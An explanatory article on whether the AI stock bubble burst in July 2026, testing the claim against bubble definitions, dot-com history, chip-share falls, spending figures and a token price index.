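# Did the AI bubble burst in July 2026? The competing verdicts and what markets did next

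## What it means to say that a bubble has burst

People who speak of an "AI bubble" claim that shares tied to artificial intelligence cost far more than the companies' future profits can justify. In July 2026 chipmakers' shares fell steeply, and commentators disagreed over whether the bubble had burst. In ordinary usage, a bubble bursts when prices fall a long way and stay down, but the commentators rarely said how far prices had to fall or how long they had to stay there.

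### Who pays whom

Money enters the AI industry when people and businesses pay AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic for chatbots, coding tools and access to models. The developers need enormous amounts of computing power and rent most of it from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft) or from younger firms such as CoreWeave, which buy chips largely with borrowed money and rent them out. Meta is also a hyperscaler, though it builds data centers mainly for its own use. Hyperscalers and rental firms in turn pay the chipmakers. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run AI models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and SK hynix, Samsung, Micron and Kioxia make the memory chips that store the processors' data.

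One company's spending is therefore another's revenue. Hyperscalers record chips and data centers as capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) and build ahead of demand. A chipmaker can report record sales while the AI developers at the other end of the chain are still losing money. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia have also all invested in AI developers, which then spend heavily on their investors' clouds and chips.

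### Measuring a fall

A drawdown is the percentage by which a price sits below its earlier peak:

drawdown = 1 − price ÷ peak

A share that peaked at $100 and now trades at $67 has a drawdown of 33 percent. To get back to $100, it must gain $33 on a base of $67, a rise of about 49 percent. For any drawdown *d*, the gain needed is *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which is 25 percent after a fall of 20 percent, 100 percent after a fall of 50 percent, and 400 percent after a fall of 80 percent. This makes rebounds easy to overrate, because a share that loses 33 percent and then gains 33 percent is still 11 percent below its peak.

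By market convention, a fall of at least 10 percent from a peak is a correction, and one of at least 20 percent is a bear market. Fortune (2020) applied the 20 percent rule on 9 March 2020, early in the pandemic, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies closed just over 19 percent below its high, 210 points short of a bear market. The broader S&P 500 index was down 34 percent by 23 March but had set a new record by August, and hardly anyone now calls that episode a burst bubble. Some definitions also require the fall to last. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Panic plunders markets* (2000), an Associated Press report, described a bear market as a "sustained" drop of more than 20 percent, but gave no length of time.

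### Why a fall proves little by itself

A bear market is defined by prices alone, but calling it a burst bubble also makes a claim about value, which nobody can look up. In theory, a share is worth the sum of everything it will ever pay its owner, with later payments discounted. If payouts grow forever at a steady rate *g* and investors demand a yearly return *r*, the share is worth next year's payout divided by (*r* − *g*). Suppose investors want 8 percent and expect growth of 5 percent. The share is then worth about 33 times next year's payout. If they cut the growth forecast to 4 percent, the multiple drops to 25. The price has fallen by a quarter, which is a bear market, and this can happen without anyone having been irrational. Higher interest rates have the same effect because they raise *r*. Forced selling by people who bought with borrowed money can also lower a price, whatever anyone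 thinks the share is worth.

University of Chicago economists Eugene Fama and Richard Thaler argued over how to identify a bubble in a video discussion that Chicago Booth Review published in 2016. Thaler began with American house prices, which had long stood at roughly 20 times rents, climbed from about 2000 and came back down after the financial crisis. Fama replied that the graph stopped too soon. He said later data showed prices returning to their old peak, so perhaps the fall was the mistake. Thaler conceded that data like this could not settle the matter. He later defined bubbles as cases where "prices exceed a rational valuation of the securities being traded", and Fama asked how to test for that. Thaler answered that the only clean tests came from oddities such as closed-end funds, whose shares can trade at prices that differ from the value of what the funds own, so he could not prove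 his suspicion about housing.

His example was a closed-end fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which owned no Cuban assets. For years it had traded 10 to 15 percent below the market value of its holdings. On the day President Obama announced warmer relations with Cuba, it shot up to 70 percent above that value. Anyone could check the error because the fund's holdings had market prices, which a chipmaker's future profits do not.

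Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Fama, defines a bubble in his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices*, as a situation in which "news of price increases spurs investor enthusiasm" that then spreads from person to person. By that definition, whether there was a bubble depends on why people bought, and a later crash is at most indirect evidence of one.

### A 40 percent threshold

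In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tried to avoid the problem of value by counting crashes. They used monthly returns to identify every case since 1928 in which an American industry's shares had returned at least 100 percent over two years, both in absolute terms and in excess of the market's return. They found 40 such run-ups. They defined a crash as a drawdown of at least 40 percent within two years of the date when the run-up first met those criteria. By that definition, 21 of the 40 crashed.

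The probability of a crash rose with the size of the run-up. It was 20 percent when an industry had beaten the market by 50 percent over two years, 53 percent at 100 percent, and 80 percent at 150 percent. Yet average returns afterwards were about the same as the market's, at 7 percent over the next year and zero over two, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that collapsed. Even the ones that crashed usually rose first, by 30 percent on average over six months, so an investor who correctly spotted the bubble and sold at once would have missed that gain.

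Of the 19 industries that did not crash, ten still had a drawdown of more than 20 percent. Software shares, whose run-up qualified in August 1978, fell 25 percent at one point but ended the two years up 128 percent. A bear market after a boom is therefore poor evidence that a bubble has burst. The 40 percent threshold separates crashes from other falls better than a 20 percent one. The largest drawdown among the industries that did not crash was 32 percent and the smallest crash was 44 percent, so any cut-off between those figures would have classified the cases the same way.

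Forty cases is a small sample, though, and the cases are not all independent, since four of the 21 crashes were part of the dot-com bust. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the analysis abroad and found 107 run-ups in 31 countries, and 53 of those run-ups ended in a crash. Their two-year window can also miss slow declines. An industry that lost 20 percent a year for four years would end up 59 percent down without counting as a crash, because it would be down only 36 percent when the window closed.

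They also looked for traits that set the crashes apart in advance. Rising volatility, heavy issues of new shares and an accelerating price all helped. Sales growth did not, at least in the American data, which weakens the common argument that fast-growing revenue justifies expensive shares.

In his Nobel lecture, Fama defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He emphasizes "predictable". In CIO's *You Can't Spot a Bubble, So Don't Even Try, Says Eugene Fama*, he argues that people recognize bubbles only after the fact, and in the Chicago discussion he attributed many supposed sightings to "20/20 hindsight". Greenwood and colleagues partly agree. They conclude that a steep rise alone does not predict low average returns, but does predict a much higher risk of a crash. *Bubbles for Fama from Sornette*, by the physicist Didier Sornette's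 group, goes further and presents an indicator, based on the pattern of the price, that the group says can diagnose a bubble before it ends.

A 53 percent chance of a crash is useful to know, but it is close to a coin toss. Fama's objection seems strongest against verdicts given partway through a fall, when the speaker has neither predicted the end nor seen it yet.

### The Nasdaq from 2000 to 2002

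The dot-com crash, which a newspaper later compared with 2026 in a table, shows how hard it is to tell at the time whether a bubble has burst. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, more than doubled in the year before its record close on 10 March 2000 (Lahart, *Sorting through the wreckage*, 2003). Five weeks later it was 34 percent lower. The Star-Bulletin reported furious selling on 14 April after a bad inflation figure, made worse by margin calls, which force investors who have bought with borrowed money to sell. The index more than recovered that Friday's loss over the next two trading days (Star-Bulletin, *Nasdaq soars 254*, 2000), but fell to a new low on 23 May (Star-Bulletin, *Dow falls 120; Nasdaq loses 5.9%*, 2000).

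When prices jumped again a week later, the Los Angeles Times (2000) warned that several major attempts at a rally in technology shares since early April had all failed. This rally continued, and by 20 June the Nasdaq was above 4,000. CNN/Money's *Nasdaq cracks 4,000 mark* (2000) quoted one market watcher who expected "another test of the March highs" and another, Vince Farrell, who said to sell. On 17 July, the date of the Star-Bulletin's *Dow slips 8.48* (2000), the index was 35 percent above its May low and only 15 percent below its peak. A claim in May that the bubble had burst would have seemed wrong in July, but right by December.

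In October the index was back within four points of its May low, according to HeraldNet's *Nasdaq flirts with year-low, saved by bargain hunting*. By 20 December it had lost more than half its peak value, according to *Wall St. ends a tough year* (Tymkiw, 2000). Two more big rallies followed. The index gained 32 percent in about two weeks from a low on 4 April 2001, according to Star-Bulletin (2001). By 22 May, the day before the selloff reported in *Wall Street selloff ends win streak for Nasdaq* (Baldwin, 2001), it was 41 percent above that low. After the attacks of 11 September it fell to another low, which Star-Bulletin (2002) put at 1,423.19, and then climbed into the new year. Even after this autumn rally, Fox News reported, the index ended 2001 about 61.4 percent below its peak. It reached its final low on 9 October 2002, according to the Associated Press in BenefitsPRO (2013).

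| Date | Nasdaq close | Below March 2000 peak | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2000 | 5,048.62 | 0% | – |
| 23 May 2000 | 3,164.55 | 37% | −37% |
| 17 July 2000 | 4,274.67 | 15% | +35% |
| 20 December 2000 | 2,332.78 | 54% | −45% |
| 4 April 2001 | 1,638.80 | 68% | −30% |
| 22 May 2001 | about 2,314 | 54% | +41% |
| 21 September 2001 | 1,423.19 | 72% | −38% |
| End of 2001 | about 1,950 | 61% | +37% |
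| 9 October 2002 | 1,114.11 | 78% | −43% |

Each of the three rallies in the table exceeded 30 percent, and each was followed by a lower low. *Wall St.: From bad to worse* (Ulick, 2001) called 2001 a year of "head fakes", in which the index had three of its four best days ever and still fell by a fifth. The Nasdaq did not close above its March 2000 record until 23 April 2015 (Fortune, 2015).

Evidence from outside the technology sector came later. In 2000, by Tymkiw's figures, 278 companies in the S&P 500 rose and 216 fell, and utilities, drug companies and property trusts did well. That looked like a rotation, a shift of money from one group of shares to another. Ulick reported that the losses spread beyond technology in 2001. By October 2002 the S&P 500 had lost 44 percent and the Dow 27 percent over the same period.

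Profits weakened during the sell-off. In 2000, Intel, Apple and Microsoft warned of disappointing results. In March 2001 the finance professor Jeremy Siegel told CNN/Money (2001) that the sell-off was a rational response to fast-weakening profits. By that December, analysts expected the year's profits at the largest American companies to fall 15.9 percent, the worst result since 1991, and businesses had cut the spending on computers and networks that had fed the boom.

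### Four tests

This history suggests judging a claim that the AI bubble has burst partly by how far prices fall and how long they take to recover. A drawdown of 20 percent is common even in booms that continue, while one of 40 percent meets the academic definition of a crash. A rebound counts as part of the same episode until prices pass their old peak. The S&P 500 did so within six months in 2020, while the Nasdaq took fifteen years after its 2000 peak.

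Judging breadth means comparing the different kinds of company in the chain. If shares in memory makers fall while those in hyperscalers and software companies rise, investors may have changed their minds about memory chips but not about AI.

The remaining test is whether spending falls too: by customers on the developers' products, by developers on computing, and by hyperscalers on chips. This test comes closest to assessing value, since this spending determines whether the old prices made sense. It is also slow, because companies report quarterly and orders placed in a boom take time to run out. Healthy sales in the first weeks after a fall are therefore weak evidence either way.

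## The rise to the June 2026 peak and Sify's case that the bubble would not burst

The Nasdaq Composite rose 23 percent in ten weeks in the spring of 2026. It touched 22,000 on 25 March and 26,000 on 7 May, according to *纳斯达克综合指数向上触及26000点* (2026), a brief in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. On 2 June it closed at a record 27,093.90. *Wall Street inches to more records thanks to booming AI stocks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, attributed the rally mainly to strong company profits and to hopes that the United States and Iran would agree to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

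Makers of AI hardware led the rise. On 2 June, Marvell Technology, a chip designer, rose 32.5 percent after Nvidia's chief executive suggested it could be the next company worth a trillion dollars. Micron had just reached that value, and Nvidia had passed $5 trillion. Alphabet, which buys this hardware, fell 3.9 percent the same day after announcing it would sell $80 billion of its own shares to help pay for its investments.

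Prices climbed faster still in Seoul, where the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, passed 8,000 on 26 May and first closed above 9,000 on 18 June. By then it had risen more than 110 percent that year, according to 每日经济新闻's *韩国KOSPI指数历史首次上破9000点，日内涨超1%，年内迄今累涨超110%* (2026). Two memory makers, Samsung and SK hynix, account for much of the index. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI hits record closing high as SK hynix extends rally*, reported that SK hynix's share price reached a record of more than 2.5 million won (about $1,650) on 17 June, partly on hopes for high-bandwidth memory, the fast chips that feed data to AI processors. A day later Lee (2026), in *Chip giants push KOSPI past 9,000, masking broader market weakness*, noted that the rest of the market was not keeping up.

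The KOSPI lost 8.29 percent on 8 June, during the climb to the peak. Jun (2026), in *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*, linked the fall to a worldwide drop in chip shares and fears of higher interest rates. Ten days later the index was 21 percent higher.

| Date in 2026 | KOSPI close | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 7,484.41 | – |
| 17 June | 8,864.24 | +18% |
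| 18 June | 9,063.84 | +2% |
| 22 June | 9,114.55 | +1% |
| 23 June | 8,203.84 | −10% |
| 25 June | 8,930.30 | +9% |
| 26 June | 8,411.21 | −6% |

The markets peaked on different days. The Nasdaq closed at 26,517.93 on 18 June, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Tech Stocks Power Wall Street to Gains* (2026), still 2 percent below its record of 2 June. Tokyo's Nikkei index reached its high of 72,831.73 during trading on 22 June, as 陈 and 蓝 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *综述丨半导体行业“见顶”担忧引发韩日股市暴跌*.

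The next day the KOSPI fell 910.71 points, its largest one-day loss in points. Samsung, SK hynix and the carmaker Hyundai each lost more than 12 percent. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026) lists three worries behind the selling: the cost of AI infrastructure in the United States, a drop in big technology shares in New York, and a plan by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to issue bonds. SpaceX had recently gone public, and some later blamed that share sale for puncturing the bubble. Jun (2026), in *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*, wrote that foreign investors were taking profits. That explanation fits the index's recovery of most of the loss within two days, but the index then fell 5.81 percent on 26 June. Jun (2026), in *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips*, again pointed to profit-taking.

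June showed something like all three of Greenwood and colleagues' warning signs: rising volatility, heavy issuance of new shares and accelerating prices. Their figures don't apply directly to the KOSPI, because they come from single industries and the KOSPI covers a whole market. But a boom in which the leading index doubles in under six months and then swings by 5 to 10 percent in a day looks more like the booms in their study that crashed than the ones that didn't.

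*The AI bubble, the bills, and the bans* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 June that Man Group, one of the world's largest hedge fund firms, had warned of growing bubble risks as companies sold more bonds to pay for AI. Sriram Reddy, a senior manager there, said enthusiasm for the sector had encouraged "significant overreach".

### Bordoloi's four columns

Satyen K. Bordoloi, a journalist and scriptwriter in Mumbai, wrote four columns for the Indian technology site Sify arguing that the AI bubble would not burst. The first appeared on 6 October 2025 and the last on 6 July 2026.

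The October column has the boldest headline, *Why the Alleged, Upcoming AI Crash Is Never Going To Happen*. In it, Bordoloi (2025) argued that AI was the goal of computing all along, since Alan Turing laid the theoretical foundation of the digital computer in 1936 and was asking by 1950 whether machines could think. On this view, money spent on AI mostly upgrades existing digital infrastructure, and spending on that infrastructure has grown for half a century with good reason. Bordoloi added that the firms paying for AI have large revenues, which many dot-com startups never had, and that people had taken up AI faster than any earlier technology.

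That half-century includes the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq lost 78 percent between 2000 and 2002 even though people kept buying computers and connecting them to the internet. Computing can keep growing for decades without supporting the price of any particular share in any particular year. Bordoloi partly conceded this. Although his headline made a stronger claim, he wrote that "a certain amount of market correction" was due and that many AI companies would disappear, and he rejected only a near-total collapse like the one in 2000.

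Three months later, that concession had become the main argument. In *The Great AI Correction of 2026*, Bordoloi (2026) predicted a "great correction" rather than a burst. He said overvalued shares would fall further, companies that stick an AI label on everything would fail, and money would move to dull but useful business software. He admitted that AI was not yet earning enough but expected this to change before long. He also argued that investors can reprice a software company in a day but cannot make a $15 billion data center vanish. That is true, but they can reprice the company that owns it. Bordoloi also never said how large the correction would be, so it is hard to think of a fall that would have proved him wrong.

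The May column has the best evidence. In *$725 Billion Investment, Best Tech Q1 Ever Says AI Bubble Isn't Bursting*, Bordoloi (2026) cited the first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had just reported. Their combined profits had grown by roughly 60 percent in a year, and they planned $725 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, up from $600 billion a few months before. The table lists the results he cited in May alongside the spending plans he gave for each company in July.

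| Company | Results cited in May 2026 | Planned spending in 2026, as cited in July |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Net income up 81% to $62.6 billion; Google Cloud revenue up 63% to more than $20 billion in the quarter | $175–185 billion |
| Amazon | Cloud revenue up 28%, to an annual rate of $150 billion | $200 billion |
| Meta | Revenue up 33% | $145 billion |
| Microsoft | AI revenue up 123%, to an annual rate of $37 billion | Near $190 billion |

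The company figures in the last column add up to $710–720 billion, slightly less than Bordoloi's total of $725 billion. The Associated Press reported that by 2 June Alphabet planned to spend as much as $190 billion, and using that figure instead of Bordoloi's older range for Alphabet makes the sum match his total exactly. However, that total uses the top of Alphabet's range and counts everything these companies planned to invest as AI spending, although the Associated Press described Alphabet's plan more loosely as "equipment and other investments". Net income is also an awkward measure of demand for AI because it can include gains on shares that a company owns, and Alphabet owns part of Anthropic.

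Bordoloi emphasized Google Cloud's $460 billion backlog of work that customers have ordered but Google has not yet delivered. At $20 billion a quarter, that is nearly six years of revenue. He also wrote that Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, had processed more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in the first quarter than in all previous years combined. Microsoft's cloud had waiting lists of six to nine months in some regions. These are strong signs that customers wanted more computing than cloud companies could supply. But the value of a backlog depends on whether customers can pay, and Bordoloi did not break it down by customer. He credited Google Cloud's growth to banks, hospitals, manufacturers and governments without saying how much came from AI developers that themselves depend on investors' money.

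Critics complain that AI money goes round in circles between the developers and their investors. Bordoloi answered with a parable in which three men each owe the next 100 rupees, and passing a single note around the room clears every debt. No one is richer, but the men have shown that they trust each other. Bordoloi argued that such trust between AI companies is a signal from the people who know the technology best. The parable seems to me to help the critics, since their complaint is that the money circulates without making anyone richer, while each company it passes through may book a sale.

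Bordoloi (2026), in *$725 Billion Down, Trillions To Go*, extended the argument from one good quarter to a decade. Railways, electrification and the early internet each took 10 to 15 years to build, and he expected the same of AI. He cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the four companies would spend $5.3 trillion between 2025 and 2030, and a McKinsey estimate that the world's data centers would need $6.7 trillion by 2030. The asset manager Brookfield forecast $7 trillion over ten years and then launched a $100 billion fund for AI infrastructure. Bordoloi took the fund as a sign of sincerity, though it also gives Brookfield a reason to want others to believe the forecast.

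Bordoloi's figures do not support his column's opening claim that AI investment has been doubling every year. He put it at about $150 billion in 2023, over $250 billion in 2024, about $580 billion in 2025 and $700–900 billion in 2026. The annual increases were therefore roughly 67 percent, 130 percent and between 21 and 55 percent. Spending was still rising, but more slowly, which is a concern for chipmakers whose share prices reflect expectations of rapid growth.

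Bordoloi also wrote that a "massive correction of overvalued stocks is most likely in the works". He noted a Forbes report that the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) might shrink to almost nothing that quarter, and that Meta's shares had fallen when it raised its spending plans. In his view, a fall in prices was a correction rather than a collapse if the underlying asset still had value afterwards, as a data center would, unlike a dot-com startup with no revenue.

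He published this before the worst of the July rout, and the "Never Going To Happen" headline was nine months old by then. Neither column is a reply to MacroBusiness, the Australian site that declared that the bubble had burst.

### What the spending can prove

Bordoloi's figures are good evidence that chipmakers had eager customers, but they don't show whether those customers will earn their money back. Roughly, if the equipment bought with $725 billion lasts five years and investors want a return of 10 percent a year, it must bring in about $191 billion a year after running costs such as electricity and staff. If it lasts ten years, it must bring in about $118 billion a year. Both estimates cover only what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

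On the five-year assumption, Microsoft's $190 billion would need to bring in about $50 billion a year. Its AI revenue was running at $37 billion before costs, but another year of growth at 123 percent would take it to about $83 billion. The investment could plausibly pay off if growth continues at about that pace while the company keeps adding equipment that also has to pay for itself. One quarter's results are not enough to tell whether it will.

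Chip shares may be too expensive even if the companies buying the chips do well. June share prices already assumed heavy spending, so a chipmaker's shares could fall despite record sales if investors had expected more. Sales growth also did not distinguish the booms that survived from the others in Greenwood and colleagues' American data, which is a problem for an argument based so largely on sales.

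Bordoloi's comparison with the dot-com years is also flawed. In May he wrote that the dot-com boom "was not an infrastructure story". Yet IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) compares today's spending with the infrastructure boom of 1998 to 2000, when companies laid huge amounts of fiber-optic cable. By July Bordoloi himself was praising the cables and server farms that outlived the crash. The fiber passes his test because it kept its value and people still use it. By his definition, then, the crash would count as a correction, even though WorldCom and Global Crossing, which owned large fiber networks, went bankrupt in 2002 and their shareholders lost nearly everything.

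He is more convincing when he says that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are far stronger than most of the companies that failed in the dot-com crash. They have other businesses and could survive a very bad investment. That makes such bankruptcies less likely among the largest companies, but holders of chip shares are less protected, because a rich customer can still stop ordering chips.

### What the token index measures

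While Bordoloi was pointing to growing use, some investors were watching a drop in the LLM Token Expenditure Index, which the data firm Silicon Data publishes daily. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and AI developers charge many of their customers by the token. The index had roughly doubled since its launch in December 2025, peaked in May and then dropped by nearly 20 percent, according to 李's early-July article *AI Token支出指数跌近20%，用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting.

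The name suggests a measure of total spending, but Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* defines it as the average price of a million tokens, weighted by how much people use each model. Leaving aside some adjustments to make models comparable, the calculation is:

index = total paid for tokens ÷ millions of tokens used

Suppose a market has two models, one priced at $5 per million tokens and the other at 50 cents. If customers use 50 million tokens of each, they pay $275 for 100 million tokens, and the index is $2.75. If they then double their use of the cheaper model and change nothing else, they pay $300 for 150 million tokens. The index falls 27 percent, to $2.00, even though neither company cut its price and both use and total spending rose.

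Lower prices or a shift toward cheaper models can therefore pull the index down. Lower use does so only if customers cut back mostly on expensive models, and has no effect if they cut back on every model in the same proportion. Models entering or leaving the index can also move it.

Even Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, misread the index. *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* describes it as tracking total spending and takes its rise as proof that cheaper tokens lead companies to spend more overall. The note under his chart correctly defines the index as a price per million tokens. His conclusion may well be right, but the index cannot show it, because it would also have doubled if companies had run the same amount of work on more expensive models.

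Chip investors cared because spending on tokens eventually pays for processors and memory. 叶 reported in *Token烧不动了？* on 10 June that the strategist Andreas Steno Larsen had called the index the most important chart in the market. Larsen warned that if token prices kept weakening, the boom in memory, hardware and data center shares might be over. Silicon Data's own commentary suggested that customers were moving to expensive models more slowly than before. Signs of thrift appeared elsewhere too. Amazon took down an internal ranking of employees' AI use after some of them ran pointless tasks to climb it. GitHub's coding assistant began charging by the token on 1 June, which raised some users' monthly bills more than tenfold.

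By early July, pessimists believed that customers were nearing the limit of what they would pay. 李 cited Allianz Research, which put the gap between growth in AI investment and growth in AI sales at about 46 percent, compared with 32 percent in the telecom bubble of 2001. Optimists replied that cheap tokens bring in new users and that AI processors and high-bandwidth memory were still in short supply. The index alone was not enough to show which side was right. It had doubled before falling 20 percent, which left it about 60 percent above where it had started, so the fall was weak evidence that the bubble had burst.

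It became harder to dismiss on 31 August, when the index fell to 97 cents, its lowest since launch and less than half its peak, as 财联社's *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026) reported. The investment manager Charles-Henry Monchau attributed the fall partly to cheap Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and partly to lower production costs. OpenAI had also cut prices for two of its models in late July. Separate data from the payments company Ramp showed that the effective price firms paid for tokens had dropped 41 percent since March, according to Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026). In October, Phillips's *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) cautioned that no single price captures the whole market.

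Cheaper tokens help AI users, but Monchau pointed out that they reduce sellers' revenue unless usage grows enough to compensate, while the sellers' commitments to pay for computing stay the same. By 21 November the index was at 65 cents, about a third of its peak or less, so customers would have to buy roughly three times as many tokens as at the peak to bring in the same revenue.

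## The first half of July and the first claim that the bubble had popped

The shares that had risen the most in the spring fell the most in July. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 US-listed chip companies, doubled in the first half of 2026, then fell 18.2 percent between the end of June and the close on 17 July (van Doorn, 2026, *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*). Nvidia was the only one of the 30 to gain over that period, and 14 lost at least a fifth of their value (van Doorn, 2026, *How your winning stock-index fund can turn on a dime*).

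The table shows falls up to about 17 July. The figures measured from 22 June come from Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026), and the rest come from *AI开始挤泡沫*, published on 20 July by the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

| Share or fund | Fall | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | about 33% | 22 June |
| Micron | nearly 30% | 22 June |
| iShares Semiconductor ETF (the same 30 chip companies) | 20% | 22 June, its record |
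| Nvidia | about 3% | 22 June |
| SK hynix | 38% | late June |
| Samsung | 31% | late June |
| Oracle | 40% | June |
| Microsoft | 31% | June |
| Meta | 12% | June |
| Amazon | 11% | June |
| Alphabet | 6% | June |

Nvidia had fallen before the other chipmakers peaked. TMTPost put Nvidia's loss since June at more than 15 percent, or $900 billion. Microsoft and Oracle, which buy chips for their clouds, lost more than the chip fund did, so the losses extended beyond hardware sellers.

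The losses hardly spread to the rest of the American market. On 16 July chip shares in the S&P 500 fell 4.3 percent, but the whole index lost only 0.51 percent, according to CommBank's *Wall Street falls as chip weakness offsets solid earnings* (2026). One strategist there put the chipmakers' weight in the index at over 20 percent, up from 8 percent three or four years earlier. At that weight the chipmakers would have pulled the index down by almost 0.9 percent, so the other companies must have risen by about 0.4 percent on average. The Nasdaq closed that day at 25,881.95, only 4.5 percent below its June record.

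### The reasons investors gave

Good results did not stop chip shares from falling. TSMC reported a 77 percent jump in quarterly profit on 16 July, and its shares fell 7 percent the next day. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, also beat expectations, and its shares fell too. Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks* quoted Barclays analysts who had warned before the results that good news might prompt investors to sell rather than buy, because so many of them already owned the AI leaders.

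Other explanations had little to do with AI. The ceasefire between the United States and Iran was breaking down, and Brent crude oil had risen to $85 a barrel, reviving fears of inflation and higher interest rates. Neil Wilson of the broker Saxo called the selling a "rotation story", with money moving from technology into energy, household goods and property. The S&P 500 figures for 16 July fit that account. South Korea's market offered investors fewer alternatives to technology, and by 17 July the KOSPI was about 25 percent below its peak, though still up 60 percent for the year.

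TMTPost saw a problem with demand and concluded that a shortage of computing had turned into a surplus. As evidence, it reported that Microsoft had broken off talks with Oracle over computing worth more than $3 billion, that the investment firm Blackstone had dropped a $100 billion data center project, and that SpaceX was renting out computing clusters under contracts worth more than $80 billion. The SpaceX contracts suggest the opposite, since Anthropic and Google were paying for the clusters. The article argued that the industry was deflating its own bubble and that rich companies would probably get through it, and it did not predict a collapse.

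Memory makers' shares looked cheap relative to expected profits. Sandisk lost 40.4 percent in the first half of July but was still up 471 percent for the year. Even so, its shares cost only 6.4 times the profit that analysts expected over the next 12 months, down from 13.6 times at the end of 2025. The higher share price and lower multiple imply that analysts raised their profit forecasts about twelvefold in under seven months. Micron's multiple fell from 7.9 to 5.7, which implies forecasts about four times as high. These multiples are useful only if the forecasts are accurate, and memory prices swing sharply. Van Doorn pointed out that Micron's revenue had dropped by 49 percent in its 2023 fiscal year.

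### Zhipu and MiniMax

The steepest falls were in Hong Kong. Shares in the Chinese AI developers Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax offered a direct stake in companies whose main business is AI models, which American investors could not yet buy. On 17 July Zhipu fell 28.49 percent to HK$1,107 and MiniMax fell 15.62 percent to HK$216, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). That left Zhipu 63 percent below its June high of HK$2,980 and MiniMax 84 percent below its March high of HK$1,330. Both fell further during trading on 20 July.

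The trigger was a competitor's new model, Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI had just released with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Moonshot claimed that K3 beat Zhipu's best model at coding and trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 overall, Bloomberg reported in *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026). Goldman Sachs attributed the two falls to worries about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese developer could stay ahead, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026).

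Losing customers to a better rival does not show that AI is worthless, and Moonshot's owners presumably gained some of what Zhipu's owners lost. K3 was a more general threat to American developers because it cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. But it cannot have started the fall in chip shares. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) noted that the selloff was already under way and that K3 seemed to make it worse.

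Zhipu's share price had already fallen 45 percent between 29 May and 12 June, when it closed at HK$1,097, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). It then nearly tripled within weeks. The crash of 17 July took it back almost exactly to its 12 June close.

Until 8 July, only about 11.74 million of Zhipu's shares could trade freely because early investors had agreed not to sell before then, according to The Bamboo Works, a site that covers Chinese companies. That was about 2.5 percent of the company, based on its share price and market value on 17 July. The end of the restriction more than tripled the number of shares that could trade freely. When so few shares trade, a modest amount of buying or selling can add or remove tens of billions of dollars of market value. Even after the crash, Zhipu was worth about $66 billion, or 66 times its yearly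 revenue of roughly $1 billion. Zhipu is the clearest case of an extreme price in the July rout, but it is a poor guide to companies with large profits.

### Did SpaceX drain the market?

John Rapley, an author and academic, wrote about another share sale for the British opinion site UnHerd on 13 July. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had begun trading on 12 June after the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history. Rapley had suggested at the time that if the share price kept rising, the AI boom might be entering a new phase, and if it fell, the bubble might have burst. In *Did SpaceX puncture the AI bubble?*, Rapley (2026) reported that the price had fallen more than 25 percent from a peak of over $200. He added that most of the Magnificent Seven stocks (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla) had been declining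 since about the start of June.

Rapley wrote that companies as large as SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic might "suck so much money out of the market" that prices would fall. An investor who sells an existing Nvidia share can put the cash back into shares, but when a company issues new shares, it receives the cash and spends it on rockets or data centers. Investors without spare cash must sell something else to pay for the new shares, and the price of what they sell falls until someone is willing to buy it.

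Standard theory suggests that the drop should be small. SpaceX's share sale does not change Nvidia's future profits, so investors with spare cash should buy Nvidia if its price falls. The argument depends on how much spare cash they have. Nicholas Colas of DataTrek Research saw "plenty of capital available", as Wittenstein and Ren (2026) reported in *AI's mega stock deals raise specter of more shares than buyers*. Greg Boutle of the bank BNP Paribas was more worried. SpaceX planned to raise at least $75 billion, and Boutle estimated that small investors and index funds might sell $50 billion of other shares to buy in, according to Ma (2026) in *SpaceX's IPO will also be a massive selling event*.

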